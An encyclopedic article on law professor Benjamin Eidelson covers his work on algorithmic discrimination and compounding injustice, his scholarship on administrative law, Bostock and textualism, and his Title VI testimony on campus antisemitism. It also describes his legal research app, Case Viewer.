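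Eidelson thinks prioritarian regard plays only a modest part in justifying discrimination law. It has no special connection with race or sex, and it does not explain why employers should help people by changing how they hire. An employer might do more for the worst off by hiring strictly on merit and giving the money it saved to them. The people who benefit from rules on indirect discrimination usually have borderline qualifications, and the worst off generally do not.

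He also thinks that Hellman's examples draw on a discomfort with exploitation. Patrick Shin had argued that an employer who uses race as a proxy for skill profits from the injustice that made the proxy work. Eidelson thinks such conduct is wrong because of what it expresses. An insurer that treats abuse as one more pricing variable seems to find the abuse tolerable, especially to women who already suspect that powerful people do not take domestic violence seriously. He supports this reading with a case in which an employer rejects a wealthy, recent African immigrant because of a generalization about Black candidates. She has suffered little racial injustice, so the rejection does not add to the harm of any earlier wrong against her, but Eidelson finds it troubling in the same way.

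If the problem lies in making use of injustice, it should disappear when a decision-maker makes no use of it. Eidelson therefore changes the early-release case so that the state gives prisoners a personality test measuring how prone they are to violence. One man scores badly because childhood abuse affected his personality, and the state refuses to release him. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse, and officials don't care how anyone's personality developed. Eidelson thinks the state owes this man the same as it owes others who are as badly off, as dangerous and as responsible for their circumstances as he is.

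Hellman could say that the state is still using the effects of the abuse against him. Eidelson answers that "using" no longer carries moral weight here, because the abuse plays no part in the state's reasons. He compares the state to a company that opens branches wherever there is unmet demand and happens to open one beside the robbed shop. The company could hold off out of charity, but the shop's owner has no right to that.

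Hellman replied in the same volume. She agreed that patterned inequality is harmful and that people have an important reason not to entrench it, but denied that this fully explains the unease about algorithmic prediction. According to a note in Eidelson's article, she still held that compounding injustice is wrong regardless of what it expresses, and suggested that their "intuitions lead in different directions". Eidelson responded that readers should consider how plausible the general principles are, as well as judging individual cases.

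The personality test is a hard case for Hellman. If two prisoners are equally dangerous, one because of abuse and the other because of a brain disease, it is hard to see why only the abused man should have an extra claim to release. Hellman does not rule out a similar reason against compounding misfortune, but the more weight she gives to misfortune, the closer she comes to prioritarian regard. Her view handles Aliyah's case better, since Aliyah seems to have a complaint whether or not hiring her would improve a racial pattern. Eidelson could reply that most of that complaint is against whoever underfunded the school, and that prioritarian regard accounts for the rest. That may not satisfy someone who thinks the employer should also care why she lacks the skills.

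### What the dispute changes for criminal history

The disagreement affects how decision-makers should treat criminal history, a standard input to tools that predict reoffending. Hellman thinks a parole board has a reason to give a prisoner's record less weight if unjustly poor schooling or childhood abuse contributed to it. Eidelson thinks past crimes would surely predict future ones even without such injustice, so a board that counts them need not be exploiting that injustice. He worries about the total effect. If Black prisoners have longer records on average, a board that relies only on records will keep more of them in prison, and their families and neighborhoods will suffer too.

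The two views therefore favor different people. A white prisoner whose record stems from childhood abuse has a specific claim on Hellman's view, but on Eidelson's only the general claim of anyone who is undeservedly badly off. A Black prisoner who has suffered little injustice has no claim on Hellman's view, though releasing him might still improve the pattern that concerns Eidelson. A board that followed Hellman would need evidence of what caused a prisoner's record, while one that followed Eidelson would need to forecast the effects of a policy change. By the logic of his mortgage example, that forecast would have to include any additional crimes and their victims.

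Eidelson cites advice from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues to make the adjustment by leaving the prediction unchanged and using it differently, for example by setting different risk thresholds for different groups. Setting different thresholds for racial groups would conflict with the colorblindness that he criticized in 2020, since officials would be treating two people with the same score differently because of race. Giving criminal records less weight for everyone would avoid this conflict but make the predictions less accurate.

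### How others have used and contested these ideas

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) relates both views to the theory of bottlenecks, the narrow points, such as an entrance exam, that people must pass to reach many opportunities. It presents Hellman as concerned with whether the initial condition was illegitimate, and Eidelson with how severe the unequal pattern is. Its example of compounding injustice is a healthcare algorithm that used past spending to estimate future need, although less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. Eidelson mentions the same algorithm but treats it as a case of choosing the wrong thing to predict. A better measure of sickness would fix much of that problem, whereas the inequality he has in mind would remain even with perfect measurement.

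A more practical proposal is to leave some decisions partly to chance. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) cites Eidelson on patterned inequality but uses the term for cases where receiving one good makes a person more likely to receive the next. This is broader than his usage, because it could happen without any link to race or sex. The proposal still fits his argument, because he observes that more random procedures would not reproduce existing patterns in the same way. The size of the drawback depends on who enters the draw. In the hiring example, a lottery among all 1,000 applicants would on average keep B's share at 20 percent, but more than three-quarters of the winners would do the job badly.

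*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) objects that Hellman's theory condemns too much. It compares an algorithm that uses historical crime data to direct police patrols with one that processes video. Hellman can criticize the patrol algorithm for compounding injustice. But unjust social conditions also contribute to racial differences in crime, so the same argument would count against the video system. Eidelson's question about exploitation gives a more plausible answer, at least for the video, since footage of an assault would be just as useful to the police in a just society.

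Eidelson's older theory of disrespect applies less clearly to automated decisions. Algorithms have no attitudes toward anyone, as he notes, so they cannot disrespect the people they score, though the people who choose and use them can. A lender who knows that her model keeps rejecting reliable borrowers from one group, and never considers how this affects them, gives their interests too little weight. Eidelson adds that employers who select on merit without regard to the unequal results often express a troubling willingness to keep patterned inequality going. But a conscientious lender might weigh everyone's interests properly and still use a model with unequal results. The disrespect theory gives little reason to object to her conduct, though the argument from patterned inequality may still apply.

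Risk scores also raise the question of treating people as individuals. Jorgensen points out that even with clean data, a score is based only on how often an outcome occurred among other people who share certain features with the person. Some philosophers conclude that detaining anyone on this basis denies her autonomy. Eidelson is more permissive in his 2020 account, where he accepts such evidence as long as officials also consider the person's own choices. Jorgensen also permits prediction in principle, but she bases the right to individual treatment on a fair distribution of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. In her view, people must be able to anticipate which variables will count against them and avoid them by acting differently. She concludes that this rules out the most common uses of algorithms in bail decisions and in policing street crime, though uses against white-collar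 crime might be justifiable.

The 2021 article remains Eidelson's main published work on automated decisions. His Berkman Klein Center profile, from about 2023, also mentions an interest in how lawyers and law professors use technology. His next philosophical essay listed in the PhilPeople directory, from 2023, is about offense and etiquette.

American statutes forbid indirect discrimination in areas such as employment and housing, but in April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The order could not repeal the statutes, and workers could still bring their own suits under federal employment law, but they could now expect less government help in challenging a hiring algorithm.

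## Public law scholarship, teaching and public work at Harvard, 2019 to 2026

Eidelson's other major article of 2021, *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court*, discussed the Supreme Court's DACA decision, which he had helped to win, together with its decision on the census a year earlier. He argued that the Court had found a new use for an old rule of administrative law.

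### Making agencies own their reasons

Administrations answer to courts and to the public. Courts ask whether an agency considered the relevant factors and avoided clear errors, while voters, Congress and the press respond to the decision itself. Judges traditionally did not intervene in that public response. Eidelson worries that an administration can escape public judgment by misstating its reasons for acting.

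Reasons matter to that judgment because they change what an act means. If a man declines to visit an elderly relative in a nursing home, people will think well of him if he feared infecting her and badly if he wanted to watch television. Likewise, ending DACA because the law requires it means something different from ending it because its beneficiaries seem unworthy. Agencies must already explain themselves to courts, and the public tends to hear the same explanation, so judges who insist on a proper one also help voters.

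Eidelson finds three kinds of explanation that the Court rejected or disfavored on this ground. The first shifts responsibility for a decision. Journalists reported that Trump could not stand being seen as mean to "defenseless kids", and he left Sessions to announce DACA's end on camera. The White House then insisted that the law gave it almost no choice. The second kind is given after the decision, like the policy reasons that Nielsen offered in 2018. The third is pretext. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court stopped the administration from adding a citizenship question to the census because the Commerce Secretary's stated reason, better enforcement of the Voting Rights Act, was not his real one. Roberts wrote that agencies owe genuine reasons to courts and "the interested public". The Regulatory Review's *Rejecting Two-Faced Explanations by Agencies* (2021) reports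 that Eidelson considers the mention of the public a "significant development".

Harold Krent, a Chicago law professor, asks in the subtitle of *The Roberts Court's Review of Administrative Action* (2022) whether the Court is promoting political accountability or "intensifying process review". The second description has some merit, because courts had refused to consider late explanations from agencies since the 1940s, and a false reason hampers judges as much as voters. Eidelson's evidence is also thin, since he relies on two 5–4 decisions, both written by Roberts. He concedes that the development could prove "a false start". Many people thought Roberts was simply protecting the Court's reputation, but Eidelson answers that lower courts must follow the opinions whatever Roberts's motives were.

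It is also unclear how much the public gains. Reporters had described the infighting over DACA well before the Court ruled, and a careful administration can learn to write explanations that survive review. But unlike press coverage, forcing officials to start again makes them take responsibility for a choice they had blamed on the law.

### What "because of sex" means after *Bostock*

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that this ban protects gay and transgender employees. It relied on what it called a "simple test" of whether the employer would have made the same decision if the employee's sex had been different. A man fired for being attracted to men would have kept his job if he had been a woman attracted to men.

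But the answer depends on what else stays the same. The imagined woman keeps her job if she is still attracted to men but loses it if she is still gay. Cases involving bisexual people are harder still, since an employer who refuses to hire them may treat men and women alike. Eidelson (2022), in *Dimensional Disparate Treatment*, argues that the Court reached the right results but that its test alone cannot explain them, which leaves the ruling open to attack and other cases uncertain.

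His solution is to separate a dimension, such as sex, from the particular classes along it, such as men and women. A key issue for him is how "fine-grained" a reader should take the statute's listed characteristics to be. On a narrow reading, "because of sex" means because the employee is a man or because she is a woman. On a broader reading, it can cover a decision that depends on sex without favoring either one. A ban on gay employees might fit the broader reading, because applying it requires knowing both the employee's sex and the sex of the people the employee is attracted to. Eidelson also applies his account to pregnancy and to stereotypes about race and gender. He defends it as what an ordinary reader who understands how legislatures express themselves would take Congress to have meant.

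Other scholars disagree about whether the Court's test needs replacing. Katie Eyer, in *The But-For Theory of Anti-Discrimination Law*, treats the test as the core of discrimination law, while Guha Krishnamurthi criticizes it in *Not the Standard You're Looking For*. Clarke (2023) challenges Eidelson on a more basic point, doubting that any formal test neatly matches the prevailing theories of what discrimination is. In *Sex Discrimination Formalism*, she finds courts using at least three tests after *Bostock*, with different results for bisexual employees, pregnancy, dress codes and restrooms. She also finds that courts have recently used such tests to reach results that fit those theories. If so, a single correct formula may matter less than Eidelson thinks. He could reply that judges who are free to choose among tests can also use that freedom to reach bad results.

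Any broad reading must also deal with separate restrooms for men and women, since nobody can enforce those without taking sex into account either. Many transgender employees would dispute the possible defense that separate restrooms treat nobody worse.

### Textualism and its exceptions

Eidelson defended his reading of Title VII by appealing to textualism, the view that judges should apply what a statute says, not what legislators privately intended or what would make better policy. A year later, he and his Harvard colleague Matthew Stephenson argued that the Court's textualists do not follow their own theory.

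The dispute concerns "substantive canons", presumptions that favor certain legal results. Under the rule of lenity, for example, judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) involved a statute that required the Environmental Protection Agency to base emission limits on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency counted replacing coal with cleaner energy as part of such a system. The majority admitted that the word "system" could cover this but ruled against the agency, presuming that Congress does not give agencies extraordinary powers without saying so specifically. Justice Kagan, for whom Eidelson had clerked, called such canons "get-out-of-text-free cards".

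In *The Incompatibility of Substantive Canons and Textualism*, Eidelson and Stephenson (2023) take up her charge. They attribute to textualists the principles that Congress makes law only by enacting a text, that judges must apply that text faithfully, and that its meaning is what a reasonable reader would take the lawmaker to have said. Whenever a substantive canon makes a difference, it moves the judge away from the result the words alone would have produced.

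They consider three ways out and reject them all. One is that judges owe a higher duty to the Constitution, which the canons protect. But judges apply some of these canons to statutes that may be constitutional, and textualists say that courts must apply valid statutes as written.

Another is to use canons only when the text is unclear. Eidelson and Stephenson show that textualists don't usually treat unclear wording as permission to look beyond the text. In *Limtiaco v. Camacho* (2007), the Court interpreted a law capping Guam's debt at ten percent of the "tax valuation" of its property. The phrase could mean market value or the lower value used for taxes. The Court's textualists conceded that it had no established definition but still chose the reading they found most natural, despite the dissenters' strong arguments that this reading served the law's purpose badly.

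The remaining defense, and the most promising, is that a canon may be part of what a reasonable reader understands. In an example Justice Barrett gave in 2023, a parent hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. The words cover an overnight trip to an amusement park, but no sensible babysitter would book one. MacPhee (2026) develops the idea against Eidelson and Stephenson, arguing that reasonable people understand texts in light of substantive values. In *The Textualist Basis for Substantive Canons*, he extends Barrett's reasoning to lenity and to the presumption that protects the powers of the states.

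This may save some canons, since people expect clear words before someone receives an unusual power. But Justice Scalia, discussing a rule against vehicles in a park, refused to let the rule's broader purposes, such as quiet or safety, decide what counts as a vehicle. If readers may consider the values behind lenity, textualists have to explain why readers may not also consider quiet and safety. Eidelson and Stephenson leave textualists with much the same choice between giving up most substantive canons and admitting that their criticisms of other methods rest on an oversimplified account of textualism.

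### Offense and admissions

Eidelson's "The Etiquette of Equality" (2023) examines complaints that something is offensive because of people's identity. His examples, according to Harvard Law School, range from tweets to the school's former shield, which came from a slaveholding family's crest. He warns of "respect inflation", in which meeting people's expectations of protection from offense leads them to expect more. But he does not think existing habits should set the standard. He and Hellman later wrote that the law of sexual harassment could never have begun if women had been entitled only to the treatment they were used to.

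The two also wrote "Unreflective Disequilibrium", about admissions after the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against Harvard. The title plays on "reflective equilibrium", the philosopher John Rawls's term for adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together. The Court barred universities from favoring applicants because of their race or assuming that minority students share a viewpoint, but allowed them to consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life.

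Defenders of the ruling can say that this rewards the student's experience and not her race. Eidelson's 2020 argument against colorblindness makes that distinction seem harder to maintain, because a reader may need to know a student's race to understand what she has overcome, even if she never writes about her race.

### Antisemitism, anti-Zionism and Title VI

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, and war began in Gaza, protests spread across American campuses. Students and federal officials accused universities of violating Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. Unlike Title VII, it does not cover religion. In *Antisemitism, Anti-Zionism, and Title VI*, Eidelson and Hellman (2025) conclude that most of these accusations face "formidable hurdles".

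Eidelson and Hellman begin with what Title VI protects. In 1987 the Supreme Court let a Jewish congregation sue vandals under an 1866 civil rights law, because people in 1866 had regarded Jews as a race. Eidelson and Hellman accept that Title VI likewise covers Jewish ancestry, though they note that the meaning of "race" had arguably narrowed by 1964, when Congress passed Title VI. The statute does not cover religious belief, whether Jewish or Catholic.

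They therefore argue that excluding Zionists is not in itself direct discrimination against Jews. Courts have similarly refused to treat a ban on locks or cornrows as a ban on Black employees. It would still be direct discrimination if students used "Zionists" as a cover for keeping out Jews, or excluded a classmate because they assumed from her looking Jewish that she was a Zionist. This fits Eidelson's 2015 definition, under which discrimination depends on the trait that the discriminator ascribes to someone.

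A university can also violate Title VI by tolerating a "hostile environment", meaning harassment severe and pervasive enough to shut a student out of her education. If students in a history class keep denying the Holocaust, unaware that a classmate is Jewish, she may find the class unbearable even though nobody has treated her differently. Eidelson and Hellman doubt that Title VI covers such cases. Even if it does, they argue, university students should expect to encounter political opinions that offend them.

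They apply this to the slogan "globalize the intifada", which makes both of them uncomfortable. Many Jews associate the word with suicide bombings, while other people use it for Palestinian resistance in general. Eidelson and Hellman say that offended students are not unreasonable and that protesters had strong reasons to choose other words. But they don't think the chant can ordinarily contribute to a hostile environment, because people may use it without meaning to insult Jews. They see a somewhat better case against student clubs that exclude Zionists, since everyone knows that many Jews regard Israel as part of their identity. Even then, a student could win damages only if the university had been deliberately indifferent.

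Their Harvard colleague Stephen Sachs disagrees in *Zionism and Title VI* (2025). He imagines a university that makes everyone denounce Zionism, and compares this to making everyone call for the abolition of Greece as the state of the Greeks. Only Greek students would have to reject their own nationhood, even though the university asked the same of everyone. Similarly, he argues, if every student had to affirm that "Asians are inferior", Asian students could reasonably feel excluded because of their race, though the rule singled nobody out.

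Sachs also warns that under the narrow reading, a university that sponsored nightly cross burnings might not violate Title VI, so long as it treated everyone the same. Several appeals courts have allowed employees to sue over offensive surroundings that targeted nobody in particular. Sachs thinks a university bears more responsibility for what protesters do when it stops enforcing its own rules and lets them decide who may cross campus.

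The central question is whether rejecting a people's state demeans the people. Sachs's argument is strongest for Israeli students, because the country in question is their national origin. Eidelson and Hellman had set those students' claims aside for lack of space. His argument is also stronger against an official pledge than against students' chants. Sachs acknowledges that if Title VI does not generally require universities to restrict lawful speech that follows campus rules, it may protect students from much less than people expect, whether the speakers are anti-Zionists or the Ku Klux Klan.

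### Testimony to the Civil Rights Commission

On February 19, 2026, Eidelson presented the argument to the US Commission on Civil Rights, which was examining the federal response to campus antisemitism. By then the government had investigated or warned at least 60 institutions, according to Harvard Law School's *Harvard Law scholar testifies before the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights*. Harvard was one of them, so Eidelson was criticizing government action against his own employer.

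In his written *Statement of Benjamin Eidelson* (2026), he added a requirement that answers part of Sachs's case. He says that when courts have found a hostile environment without any targeting, the conduct demeaned a legally protected group that included the plaintiff. Pornography all over a workplace, for example, expresses contempt for women, and so for each woman there. The government's finding against Harvard relied partly on students who sat silently in a library with slogans such as "Justice for Palestine" taped to their laptops. Eidelson argues that these slogans were about a war and a university, not about people of Jewish or Israeli ancestry. He accepts that swastikas and "Jews will not replace us" banners are different, because they allow only one interpretation.

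Another witness, Mark Goldfeder, argued that Zionism is part of many Jews' "actual physical identity", since Zion is a hill where Jews come from. Eidelson answered that Zionism is a belief or a movement, and that nobody inherits a belief about who should govern a territory. At the hearing he cited a study in which young Jews in the Boston area were more likely to call themselves anti-Zionist than Zionist. He agreed that using "Zionist" to mean "Jew" to exclude Jews would violate Title VI, but said the government must prove this rather than presume it.

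Eidelson also advised the commissioners not to rely on general counts of antisemitic incidents, which include acts that Title VI does not cover. He urged them not to recommend extending the statute to anti-Israel protest, because that would turn "a shield for people" into a shield for ideas. This is a powerful point about political speech, but it leaves some Jewish students with little federal protection. If classmates tormented a student for keeping kosher out of purely religious hostility, the student would have no claim under Title VI. Eidelson says universities should protect such students anyway. But he doubts that using federal civil rights law to police campus activism, as distinct from conventional harassment, will ever produce the open and respectful campuses students deserve.

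His warning about the reach of federal power had already grown stronger in December 2025, when the Justice Department repealed its regulations against indirect discrimination. The broadest theory of a hostile environment may depend on such regulations, so the administration's campaign against them could weaken its case against the universities, as Eidelson and Hellman had predicted.

### Teaching and the Frankfurter chair

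Eidelson became a full professor on July 1, 2023, after a faculty vote that spring. By then he had spent three years helping to run a workshop that brings philosophers of law to Harvard. He teaches constitutional law to first-year students. In the school's announcement of his promotion, the dean, John Manning, called him "a brilliant scholar", and a student called him "the perfect devil's advocate".

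Eidelson's faculty page calls him the Felix Frankfurter Professor, a chair previously held by Noah Feldman, who had written about Eidelson's DACA argument in 2019. In October 2025, the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard appoints four University Professors* (2025) reported Feldman's move to a University Professorship, Harvard's highest faculty rank. Eidelson probably took the chair after his February 2026 hearing, since he signed his testimony as "Professor of Law", but the exact date is uncertain.

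### Case Viewer

Eidelson also wrote Case Viewer, an app for Mac, iPhone and iPad that finds court opinions and federal statutes and displays them without the clutter of commercial legal databases. It draws on free sources, including the Library of Congress and Harvard's digitized collection of American case law. He released a test version in 2023, and Chad Weider, a former lead engineer at Twitter, later helped him prepare it for wider release. The basic app is free, with a small charge for extra features.

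Some of those features use a large language model. Harvard Law School describes margin notes that label the steps of a judge's reasoning. According to the App Store, version 1.5.1 replaced these notes with an analytic table of contents that links to particular paragraphs. The app also has a chatbot that bases its answers on the text of the opinion. Its answers are easier to check than a general chatbot's because the opinion is on the same screen, but the model may still misread a difficult passage. Eidelson considers the commercial services better for complex searches and does not present the app as a replacement for them.

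In Harvard's article, his colleagues Jack Goldsmith and Lawrence Lessig praise the app. Eidelson told the school that a student he had never met once stopped him outside his son's daycare to thank him for it, and said this never happens with his law review articles.
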